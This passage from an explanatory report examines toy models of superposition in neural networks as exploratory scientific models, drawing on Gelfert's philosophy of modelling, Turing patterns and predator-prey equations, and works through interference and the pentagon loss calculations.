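# Toy models of superposition as exploratory models: the concepts they supplied and what they cannot show

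## The toy network and the question it raises

Toy models of superposition are very small neural networks that researchers train on made-up data to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a sentence. The networks come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard University. They belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers know almost everything about how these small networks behave, but they have not settled how much that behaviour reveals about large networks or what kind of scientific model the small ones are.

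### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore produces 1,000 activations for each input, which one can treat as a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per neuron. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the output, and nobody decides in advance what any single neuron will respond to.

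Reading a network would be easy if each neuron stood for one feature, and some neurons do. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular orientation. They gave seven lines of evidence, including a test in which they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and got behaviour close to the original's.

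A feature can also correspond to a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular mixture of neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to encode words. The vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction encoded gender and another royalty. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature has such a direction and the features add up. When features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. One reason to expect linear representations is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

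Features are harder to define in a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. These neurons are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one feature are called monosemantic. One polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they do not, and that the neuron instead responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts.

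Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network by following its connections. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Language models seem to have this problem more than image models do. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 write short explanations for some 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent of the total.

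*Zoom In* offered an explanation for why training would produce such neurons, based on a detail of InceptionV1. One layer of that network contains a clean car detector. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can still distinguish the two.

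Two mathematical results make the idea plausible. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Work on compressed sensing also shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter summary, provided that most of the numbers are zero. The superposition hypothesis combines these results. It holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and that this works because few features are active at once.

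The idea is older than the circuits work. Elhage and colleagues, in the revised web version of their paper, trace it to *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016), a study of words with several meanings, such as "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora and colleagues argued that the embedding of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its separate meanings would have had, with weights that depend on how often each meaning occurs. To test this, they took pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new token throughout a body of text, and compared the new token's vector with the predicted sum. With one common embedding method, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for ten pairs and 0.77 for 30,000. They also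 used sparse coding, which rewrites vectors as sums of a few items from a larger dictionary, to recover the meanings of real words.

By 2020, researchers had observed polysemantic neurons and favoured superposition as the explanation. The observation and the explanation are easy to confuse, and the Alignment Forum post was written to separate them. It describes ways a neuron can look polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a small network has to multiply two numbers, x and y, a natural method is to use some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Someone who varies one input at a time will find that these neurons react to both x and y and may call them polysemantic, although the network has only two features to store and ample room for them. Such cases are difficult to rule out in a real network because nobody has a list of its true features to count and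 compare with the number of dimensions.

### The basic toy network

Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. The input to their network is a vector x with n coordinates, and each coordinate xᵢ is one feature. They asked the reader to imagine x as the activations of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. On any given input, each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity. Otherwise its value is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that the feature is active. Each feature also has a fixed importance Iᵢ, which determines how heavily errors on that feature count in the training loss.

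These choices reflect three assumptions about real data: features are sparse, they outnumber neurons, and some matter more than others. Sparsity has some support from everyday cases, since most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The uniform distribution has no such support, and Elhage and colleagues call it arbitrary. The basic version also treats features as independent of one another, which real features presumably are not.

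The network has to squeeze x into a smaller space and then rebuild it. The first step is

h = Wx

where h is a vector with m coordinates, m is smaller than n, and W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i of the grid, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i gets in the small space. The second step is

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the direction in which it wrote it. The vector b holds one adjustable number per feature, the bias, which shifts the result up or down before the ReLU removes anything negative. The output x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. For a single feature the formula becomes

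x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of its direction, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if it doesn't represent it at all. The sum is interference, the signal that leaks in from every other active feature. Each feature's contribution to the sum depends on the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is zero when the two directions are at right angles.

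Training changes W and b so as to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by its importance and added up over features and inputs.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the final ReLU. However sparse the data, this linear version always keeps the m most important features, puts them at right angles and discards the rest. This is essentially the solution found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for compressing data. Any superposition in the full network therefore depends on the ReLU. This dependence comes from how the loss balances the benefit of storing a feature against the error caused by interference.

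### Five features in two dimensions

The paper's opening example has n = 5 features of differing importance and m = 2 dimensions, so training adjusts only ten weights and five biases. The five feature directions can be drawn as arrows in a plane.

When the data are dense, the network does what the linear version does: it keeps the two most important features, places their arrows at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps the four most important features, in two pairs whose arrows point in opposite directions, and still drops the fifth. At 90 percent sparsity it keeps all five, and their arrows form a regular pentagon.

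The opposite pairs are the simplest illustration of why sparsity matters. In each pair, two features share one line, the first pointing right and the second pointing left. Suppose there is no bias. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, then h is 0.8. The network returns 0.8 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because the ReLU turns −0.8 into 0. Both answers are correct. If the second feature is also active, with value 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0, both wrong. The arrangement fails only when both features are active, which happens on every input with dense data but on 4 percent of inputs at 80 percent sparsity.

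A pentagon is a riskier arrangement because neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart. If every arrow has length 1, an active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to the readout of each neighbour. The ReLU does not remove this addition because it is positive, but a negative bias can suppress some of it. Sparsity also helps, because fewer inputs have several features active at once. With five features, about 8 percent of inputs have two or more active at 90 percent sparsity, compared with 26 percent at 80 percent sparsity.

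Larger versions gave similar results. With 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20, as sparsity rose, the less important features went into superposition first and the more important ones followed. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI worked from an early draft and reproduced the basic results with their own code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them.

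Elhage and colleagues claimed that, as far as they knew, nobody had "unambiguously demonstrated" superposition in a neural network before, though they did not claim to have originated the idea. The claim to a first demonstration seems fair given what they supplied. They chose the features, made them sparse and made the middle of the network too narrow to give each feature its own dimension. They did not specify that the network should represent the extra features, or how it should arrange them, and the linear version, given the same data, never represented them. Because the features are known, one can check directly that five of them share two dimensions. The revised version calls the sparse description the "ground truth" of this network, more than a convenient reading of it.

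### What the toy network is a model of

Philosophers of science usually begin with models that represent some part of the world, called the model's target system. The target of a wooden car in a wind tunnel is a real car, and the target of the billiard-ball model of a gas is a gas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), a model that represents a target must at least let people form hypotheses about the target by reasoning about the model. One can then ask how accurate those hypotheses are. The entry adds that accuracy is not the only virtue a model can have, and that some scientific models, such as those of the ether, have no actual target.

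The obvious target for the toy network is a large trained network, such as a language model, but the initial case for it as a representation of that target was weak. "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though it later calls the toy networks "useful proxies" and lists some resemblances. Real layers often mix clean neurons with polysemantic ones, as some of the toy networks do. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer, and the toy networks show more superposition as features become rarer. These comparisons are qualitative, and other explanations of polysemantic neurons could account for at least some of them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry, including the pentagons, would.

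Whether superposition occurs in large language models is still not settled. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes it as a hypothesis, noting that polysemantic neurons do not prove it and that methods for extracting interpretable features can also succeed where there is no superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, calls features and superposition a "pragmatically useful theory" that "still isn't that tested".

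The paper has nevertheless had a large effect on research. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, present the sequence as one to imitate: a hypothesis about how networks represent features, a test in a toy setting, and then a practical tool, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sparse combinations of many candidate features. The toy model has had this influence while its resemblance to any target remains in doubt, so it may have served some purpose other than representing a target.

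Philosophy has a category for such cases, the exploratory model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, exploratory models serve as a starting point for further work, and scientists do not propose them in the first place to learn about a specific target. The entry names Axel Gelfert and Michela Massimi among the philosophers who have written about them, and one of Gelfert's examples is the early mathematics of predators and prey. Extending the idea to small neural networks requires a separate argument.

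This report tests the thesis that the toy networks contributed to science mainly by supplying and sharpening concepts, and only secondarily by representing real systems. The concepts are interference, phase change (a sudden switch in the best way to store a feature as its density or importance varies smoothly) and privileged basis (a set of axes that features are more likely to line up with because the architecture or training makes those axes special). The thesis would fail if the concepts were already clear and usable before 2022, because the toy networks would then have added little to them. It would also fail if the concepts are useful only to the extent that large networks resemble the small ones, because the toy networks' contribution would then depend primarily on how well they represent real systems.

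## What makes a model exploratory: Gelfert's account

Axel Gelfert, a philosopher of science, based his account of exploratory models on earlier work about experiments. In 1997, Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently described experiments that do not test a theory, and both called this exploratory experimentation. Steinle, in *Entering New Fields*, drew on nineteenth-century research into electromagnetism and placed such experiments in periods when scientists have no theory of their subject and sometimes no settled concepts for describing it. Burian drew on mid-twentieth-century histochemistry, the study of where particular chemicals occur in tissue.

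Exploratory experiments still follow a method. The experimenter varies many conditions, notes which changes affect the result, strips the set-up down to what the effect requires and tries to state a rule, often in the form "if this, then that". Sometimes existing terms cannot express the rule, and the experimenter has to revise them or introduce new ones. Steinle therefore described the aim as finding regularities together with the "proper concepts and classifications" for stating them. The experimenter needs background theory to build the apparatus and interpret its readings, but lacks a theory of the phenomenon itself that would narrow down the possible results in advance.

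Gelfert (2018), in *Models in Search of Targets*, extended this idea to models. He argued that exploration is a core function of scientific models, alongside explanation, prediction and representation, and that a model can be worth having for exploration even when it does the other three badly.

Gelfert distinguishes exploration from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Abduction starts with a phenomenon to explain, whereas an explorer may not yet know whether a set of observations amounts to a single phenomenon. Exploration also differs from heuristic appraisal, the philosopher Thomas Nickles's term for judging how promising an idea or technique is and whether it deserves time and money. Scientists make such judgements at every stage of research, including long after they have settled on a theory.

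Research on superposition includes all three activities. Olah and colleagues reasoned abductively in 2020 when they proposed superposition to explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. The later decision to study networks with five features, when much larger ones were available, required heuristic appraisal. Elhage and colleagues were exploring when they trained these networks at a series of sparsity levels and recorded the resulting feature directions.

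### Four uses of an exploratory model

Gelfert distinguishes four exploratory functions. A model can be a starting point for further inquiry, a proof of principle, a potential explanation, or a way to reassess what the target system should be. He regards the list as incomplete and allows one model to have several functions at once.

His example of a starting point comes from traffic research. Early models treated traffic as a fluid and failed to explain much of what human drivers do. In 1953 the engineer Louis Pipes proposed instead that each driver responds to the car in front:

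xₙ₋₁ = xₙ + d + Tvₙ + lₙ₋₁

Here xₙ is the position of a car and xₙ₋₁ the position of the car ahead of it. The distance between the two positions is the sum of the distance d that drivers leave when standing still, a "legal distance" Tvₙ that grows with the follower's speed vₙ, and the length lₙ₋₁ of the car in front. If d is 2 metres, T is 1 second, the front car is 4.5 metres long and the follower travels at 20 metres per second, the two positions are 26.5 metres apart. The equation omits nearly everything about real driving, such as reaction times. It was valuable because it treated traffic as the combined effect of drivers reacting to one another, an idea that later researchers developed into a large family of more realistic models.

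Proof of principle and potential explanation share an example, the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = x(a − αy)

dy/dt = y(βx − b)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Prey multiply at rate a, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on both populations. Predators die at rate b and reproduce faster when there is more prey. The constants α and β set the strength of each population's effect on the other.

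Prey numbers (x) rise whenever predator numbers (y) are below a/α, and predator numbers rise whenever x is above b/β. When predators are scarce, prey multiply until they pass b/β, and predators then begin to multiply too. Once predators pass a/α, prey decline until there are too few to sustain the predators, whose numbers then fall until the prey can recover. The populations stay constant only if both are at these values, and any disturbance starts a cycle that neither grows nor dies away.

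The model is a proof of principle that smooth equations can describe animal populations. This was not obvious, because animals come in whole numbers and are born one at a time, but the equations reproduce the general behaviour. The model is also a potential explanation of cycles that had puzzled observers, such as those of lynx and snowshoe hares around Hudson's Bay and of sharks and their prey in the Adriatic. Such cycles could arise from the two species alone, without famine or disease.

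Gelfert's earlier book, *How to Do Science with Models*, had presented the model only as a proof of principle. In her review, Knuuttila objected that the model could also serve as a potential or even an actual explanation. She took this to show that a model's functions belong to its uses rather than to the model itself. Her point also applies to neural networks. Calling a toy network exploratory describes what researchers did with it, and others may use the same network to represent something.

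Reassessing the target is the least familiar function. When a model doesn't fit its target, researchers normally change the model. Gelfert points out that in exploratory research the target itself may be poorly defined, or the model may suit a neighbouring phenomenon better than the one its makers intended. In his main case, more than forty years passed before researchers found a convincing target for the model.

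### The case of Turing patterns

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing published "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis", a paper on how living things acquire their shape. An early embryo is roughly spherical, but the animal it grows into, such as a horse in Turing's example, is not, so something must break the symmetry. Turing noted that no embryo is perfectly symmetrical to begin with, and he looked for a process that would amplify its small random irregularities into a definite pattern.

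His proposal involved two chemicals that spread through the tissue and react with each other. Gelfert labels them P and S. P promotes its own production and also the production of S, while S suppresses P. The crucial condition is that S spreads much faster than P. With u for the concentration of P and v for that of S, the model has the form

∂u/∂t = F(u, v) − dᵤu + DᵤΔu

∂v/∂t = G(u, v) − dᵥv + DᵥΔv

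In each line, the first term on the right is production, which depends on both chemicals. The second is breakdown, and the third is diffusion, which carries a chemical from where it is more concentrated to where it is less concentrated. For S to spread faster, Dᵥ must be larger than Dᵤ.

Suppose one spot contains slightly more P than its surroundings. P makes more of itself there, so the peak grows. It also makes S, which spreads outward and prevents P from building up nearby. Farther away, S is too dilute to suppress P, and another peak can form. This produces a row of peaks at fairly regular intervals. Depending on the constants and the shape of the tissue, the same equations give spots, stripes or swirls, many of which look like the coats of leopards and giraffes or the skin of zebrafish.

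Turing called this "a possible mechanism" and described the systems in his paper as imaginary. The biological examples he suggested were unfortunate. He began by promising a model of the growing embryo, but biologists later found that the fruit fly embryo forms its segments through a sequence of several groups of genes, each controlling a different aspect of the body plan. In plants, his model gave a reasonable account of the five to nine leaves that woodruff grows in a ring, but it implied that all petal numbers within a certain range should be about equally common. Turing himself pointed out that flowers with five petals are very common and flowers with seven are rare.

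Most developmental biologists considered Turing's model elegant but irrelevant, and few had the mathematics to work with it. In 1969 Lewis Wolpert offered them a simpler alternative, the French flag model. In this model, the left edge of a strip of tissue produces a single chemical whose concentration falls steadily from left to right, so the local concentration indicates each cell's position. Cells turn blue above one threshold, red below a lower one and white in between, forming a French flag. The strip has three bands whatever its length, whereas Turing's mechanism would tend to add stripes as the tissue got longer. Experiments on chick embryos had already found a ridge of tissue at the tip of the growing limb that seemed to produce this kind of signal. When Stuart Newman and Harry Frisch published a Turing-like model of the chick limb in 1979, it did little to change the prevailing view.

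The revival began in 1995, when Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai compared the stripes of the emperor angelfish with computer simulations of Turing's equations. They found that as the fish grew, its stripes kept their spacing by rearranging, as they did in the simulations. Gelfert describes them as removing part of a stripe with a laser, but that experiment came later and used zebrafish. Under the French flag model, one would expect the missing piece to grow back in place. Instead, the stripe below bent upward into the gap and kept its distance from its neighbours, as it would in a Turing system.

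Zebrafish patterns come from direct interactions between neighbouring pigment cells, which encourage one another at short range and inhibit one another at long range, rather than from two chemicals diffusing at different speeds. Taken literally, Turing's model is therefore wrong about zebrafish. But the model and the fish share a more general process, local activation combined with long-range inhibition, which can occur in different materials. Biologists have since combined Turing's and Wolpert's ideas. Many now think that in the developing limb, a Turing-like process lays down a repeating series of digits and a Wolpert-like signal makes each digit different.

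Gelfert concludes that biologists who judged Turing's model purely as a representation would have had to call it a failure for decades, and that its survival makes sense only if its main function was exploratory. The second claim is open to dispute. Biologists returned to the model because fish turned out to behave as its equations predict, which could also be described as a belated success at representing something more abstract than two particular chemicals. The case does show that a model can be wrong about its material and right about the type of process, and that people may need a long time to discover which process that is. It helps less in judging a new model, because in 1980 it was hard to tell whether Turing's equations, though elegant, would lead anywhere.

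### How well the toy network fits

Gelfert took his examples from the natural sciences and traffic engineering. Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen applied his functions to machine learning in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where they considered techniques that scientists use to find out what a trained network is doing. For Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, ranking the inputs by their influence on a prediction can reveal whether the network has picked up a real risk factor or a coincidence, and so what it is a model of. Asking which changes to a patient's record would alter the prediction can suggest causes to investigate, so this technique serves as a starting point. Comparing a network's internal responses to 118 photographs with recordings of human brains looking at the same photographs can produce potential explanations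 of human vision. A later version of the paper, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps these three uses. In all three, the network stands for something like a disease or a brain, whereas the toy network's obvious target is other neural networks.

The toy network has been a starting point, since researchers followed it with sparse autoencoders and applied those to large language models. This only partly resembles the traffic case, because Pipes's successors added to his model to make it more realistic, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining large networks. Arora and colleagues had also used a similar technique, sparse coding, six years before the toy network existed, so sparse autoencoders did not depend entirely on it.

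The toy models best fit Gelfert's category of proof of principle, in both of the senses he illustrates with predator-prey models. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can be studied using invented features, and that ordinary training can produce it. The second result is stronger than its counterpart in ecology because the toy network is itself a neural network, whereas the Lotka-Volterra equations only describe animal populations. A single case is therefore enough to prove that some neural networks use superposition.

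The toy network is also a potential explanation of polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues' network developed superposition without being explicitly trained to produce it, much as Lotka and Volterra's model produced cycles without famine. But there are rival explanations of polysemantic neurons, and the basic network doesn't explain why particular neurons respond to several features. Rotating all its feature directions together leaves its output unchanged, so nothing ties the directions to individual neurons. A full explanation also requires the idea of a privileged basis.

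Of Gelfert's functions, reassessing the target is the hardest to find in the toy network. The network appeared when interpretability researchers were turning from single neurons to directions in activation space. It encouraged that change but did not begin it, because *Zoom In* had already described a car feature spread over several neurons. The three competing definitions of "feature" do suggest that the target is as poorly defined as Gelfert's account requires. The parallel with Turing would be closer if researchers found that large networks manage the same trade-off between storing more features and keeping them apart, but by different means from the toy network's.

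### What the label excludes

Almost any influential piece of early research could be called a starting point, so calling the toy network one does little to distinguish it. Gelfert raises this worry himself. Nearly everything a scientist does early in research is meant to help later inquiry, so a sketch on the back of an envelope might count as an exploratory model. He answers that philosophers should use the label sparingly, and that history and context usually let them distinguish uninformed guesswork from exploration that led to better models.

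This answer relies on hindsight, because nobody can know at the time what a sketch will lead to. *Exploratory Models and Exploratory Modelling in Science* (2018), a call for papers that Gelfert wrote with Grant Fisher and Steinle for Perspectives on Science, offers a better criterion. It treats research as exploratory when researchers have no workable theory of the subject to rely on. Being early, abstract or unrealistic is not enough. Researchers can usually tell at the time whether they have such a theory. In 2022 there was a mathematics of compressed sensing but no theory of how trained networks represent features, so the toy network meets this criterion.

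The criterion also explains why an old and well-studied model can still be exploratory. In *Cultures of Modelling*, Gelfert (2019) discusses the physicist Rudolf Peierls's remarks on the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of atoms that each point one of two ways. Peierls considered the model unrealistic for magnets and only slightly better for alloys, but physicists still learned from it. Lars Onsager's exact solution for a flat grid showed that the specific heat, the heat needed to warm the material by one degree, tends to infinity as the temperature approaches the critical point, which helped physicists develop the theory of phase transitions. Gelfert argues that settling on a definite target too soon can hold research back, so a model's lack of one is not always early confusion that scientists should clear up.

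Salis (2017), in *Models and exploratory models*, makes the opposite complaint, that Gelfert's notion is too narrow. She prefers a definition that Steve Bankes gave in 1993 for computer models used in policy analysis. For Bankes, modelling is exploratory when researchers know too little to build a reliable stand-in for the real system, so they guess at the details and compute what would happen if the guesses were right. They may know too little because they lack a theory, lack data or cannot run the necessary experiments. The toy network also qualifies under this definition, since its uniformly distributed feature values are such a guess.

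### The missing function: supplying concepts

Gelfert's four functions do not include supplying concepts, although the literature he started from emphasises it. For Steinle, finding the right concepts is part of the purpose of exploratory experiments. Gelfert also cites the ecologist Peter Taylor, who wrote in 1989 that a general scheme in biology becomes an exploratory tool once someone expresses it mathematically. Researchers can then change its parameters, turn constants into variables or add delays, and see how the behaviour changes. In Gelfert's summary, this may suggest new terms and classifications as well as new questions.

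Gelfert has invited additions to his list of exploratory functions, and he has already changed it once. In *The Exploratory Role of Idealizations and Limiting Cases in Models*, Shech and Gelfert replaced the function of serving as a starting point with that of exploring what a theory's structure allows it to represent. Anyone who wants to add supplying concepts to the list has to show that the other functions don't already cover it.

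A concept can remain useful after the explanation it came with has failed. In zebrafish, the explanation by two diffusing chemicals failed, but the concept of local activation with long-range inhibition helped biologists recognise that interacting cells were doing the same thing. Gelfert presents this as a change of target, but biologists could hardly have moved the model from chemicals to cells without a concept general enough to cover both. Concepts also differ from starting points, which show their value through the research that builds on them, because a concept can be useful to people who never work with the model again.

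Salis reads Gelfert as defining exploratory models, like exploratory experiments, as ones that help to form and stabilise new conceptual frameworks. Concept formation would then underlie all four functions and would not need to be added as a separate one. Gelfert's examples do not support this reading very well. He credits the Lotka-Volterra model with showing that continuous equations can describe populations of discrete animals and with offering an explanation of population cycles, and neither achievement depends on a new concept.

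The closest existing proposal comes from psychology. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer distinguish four kinds of exploratory modelling: drawing out the consequences of a finished theory, making vague ideas explicit, examining how an experiment's design affects its data, and mapping what is possible under different assumptions. (Michela Massimi's work on exploratory models concerns the last kind.) Feest and Devezer call the second kind conceptual exploration. Writing a vague idea as an equation or a program forces a researcher to say exactly what it assumes. Others can then vary those assumptions to see what depends on them.

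Conceptual exploration in this sense clarifies ideas that people already have, which is most of what the toy network did for interpretability. "Interference" and "phase change" are old terms from physics, and Olah and colleagues had named superposition in 2020. Feest and Devezer also describe how exploration can extend a concept. For example, someone searching an unknown region for food needs some idea of what food looks and smells like, but may return with a wider idea of what is edible. Feest and Devezer use "conceptual openness" to describe situations where researchers do not yet know how far their existing concepts apply, as was the case in interpretability in 2022.

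A model serves this additional function, supplying or sharpening a concept, when researchers who vary it find behaviour that their existing terms describe badly, and can use the model to define a better term exactly. A new name alone is not enough. Before the toy network, researchers could already say that features share dimensions. Because each feature in the toy network has a known direction, Elhage and colleagues could define feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, and calculate it for every feature. Whether such terms prove fruitful has to be tested separately.

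### An experiment or a set of equations

Steinle wrote about experiments, and his claims about concepts may not carry over to models. Gelfert himself doubts one part of the comparison. He argues that varying the conditions of a laboratory experiment takes skill, but that changing a number in an equation may be too easy to count as exploration in more than a general sense. Salis replies that Gelfert gives no reason why difficulty should matter. She points to a self-described exploratory study in which researchers varied the parameters of a model of the nerve circuits a lamprey uses to swim, to find out what would have to change for a salamander.

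Varying a parameter of the toy network matters because nobody can simply read the result off the network's formulas. Zednik and Boelsen distinguish the algorithm that trains a network, which programmers choose, from the algorithm the network learns, which they have to uncover afterwards. The formulas for the toy network's output and loss fit on two lines, but Elhage and colleagues had to train networks and look at the weights to find that features can form a pentagon.

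That alone does not make the toy network an experiment, since biologists also needed computers to see in detail what Turing's equations predicted. Some facts about the toy network also don't come from training it. The solution for the version without a ReLU, for example, was already known from statistics. A clearer difference is that a toy network is made of the same things as a language model, weights and activations shaped by training, whereas Turing's equations describe tissue but are not made of it. In this respect the toy network resembles a laboratory animal bred to be simple and raised in an artificial environment. Here the environment is the data, which the researchers made up.

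Feest and Devezer regard simulation as akin to exploratory experimentation, because both involve varying parameters to map the possible outcomes. They add that changing an assumption in a simulation shows how much the model's behaviour depends on it, but does not test whether the assumption is true of the target. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition in their networks depends on sparsity, but they could not use the same method to find out whether a language model's features are sparse. This restriction matters little for forming concepts, since a term can have an exact meaning in the toy network before anyone knows whether it applies elsewhere.

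## Interference: how features disturb one another

Interference is the leak from other active features, and it appears in the formula for the toy network's output as a sum of dot products. Elhage and colleagues used the loss to work out when interference is worth accepting, which the formula alone does not show. They split the loss into one part that falls as the network represents more features and another that rises as the features' directions overlap.

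### Why a linear network never gains from sharing

The split is easiest to see without the ReLU and the bias. The error on feature i is then

xᵢ − x′ᵢ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ

Suppose that the feature values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. (The toy data are never negative, so this is a simplification.) Squaring the error produces some terms that multiply two different features together, and these average to zero over many inputs. Only the squares remain:

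L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli on how linear networks learn. They call the first sum feature benefit. Each of its terms falls from Iᵢ to 0 as the length of the feature's direction grows from 0 to 1. The second sum is interference. Because the dot products are squared, a positive overlap adds as much to this sum as a negative one of the same size.

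In a linear network, interference always cancels any benefit of representing extra features. If every importance is 1, the loss measures how far the matrix WᵀW is from the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Because WᵀW passes the input through only m dimensions, it must send at least n − m independent input directions to zero, and each of these adds at least 1 to the loss. The loss therefore cannot fall below n − m, which is also the loss from simply dropping n − m features. Some arrangements with overlapping features match this loss, but none has a lower one. If the importances all differ, the only optimal solution is to drop the n − m least important features.

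### What the ReLU changes

For the full network, Elhage and colleagues grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ collects the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. With five features at 95 percent sparsity, about 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have one and only 2 percent have more. L₀ merely penalises positive biases, since the right output for an empty input is zero. When data are very sparse, the arrangement of the features therefore depends mostly on L₁. If the one active feature has the value 1, then

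L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

In the second sum, feature i is active and feature j is inactive, so the correct output for j is 0. Negative interference, which comes from directions more than 90 degrees apart, causes no error here if there is no bias, because the ReLU removes it as it does in the opposite pairs. Positive interference causes an error unless bⱼ is negative enough to cancel it.

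### The pentagon, worked through

In a model with no bias, five features of importance 1 can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1 arranged in a regular pentagon. Each direction has a dot product of 0.309 with its two neighbours, at 72 degrees, and −0.809 with the other two, at 144 degrees. The squares are 0.0955 and 0.6545. In the linear formula, each feature contributes 2 × (0.0955 + 0.6545) = 1.5, so the total interference is 7.5. In the ReLU formula, only the neighbours count, so the total is 5 × 2 × 0.0955, or about 0.95.

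The alternatives are to drop three features, or to drop one and put the other four in two opposite pairs. In the second case, the two features in each pair have a dot product of −1, which adds 4 in total to the linear loss and nothing to the ReLU loss.

| Arrangement | Linear loss | ReLU loss, one active feature |
|---|---|---|
| Keep two features, drop three | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, drop one | 5 | 1 |
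| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

With the ReLU, the pentagon has a lower loss than dropping three features, whereas in the linear network it has a higher one. Shortening the pentagon's directions would help the linear network, but even at the best squared length, 0.4, the loss only falls to 3, the same as dropping three features.

Without a bias, the pentagon's loss is only slightly lower than that of the opposite pairs, but a negative bias widens the gap. If the squared length of each direction rises to 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, an active feature with value 1 gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and each neighbour gives 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so every output is correct. Weaker values come out too low, however, and a feature with value 0.5 gives only 0.28. Averaged over all values from 0 to 1, these settings halve the pentagon's loss from 0.32 to 0.16, while the loss of the opposite pairs stays at about 0.33. The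 pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained show a milder form of the same compromise, with slightly negative biases and directions a little longer than 1.

### What was inherited and what was new

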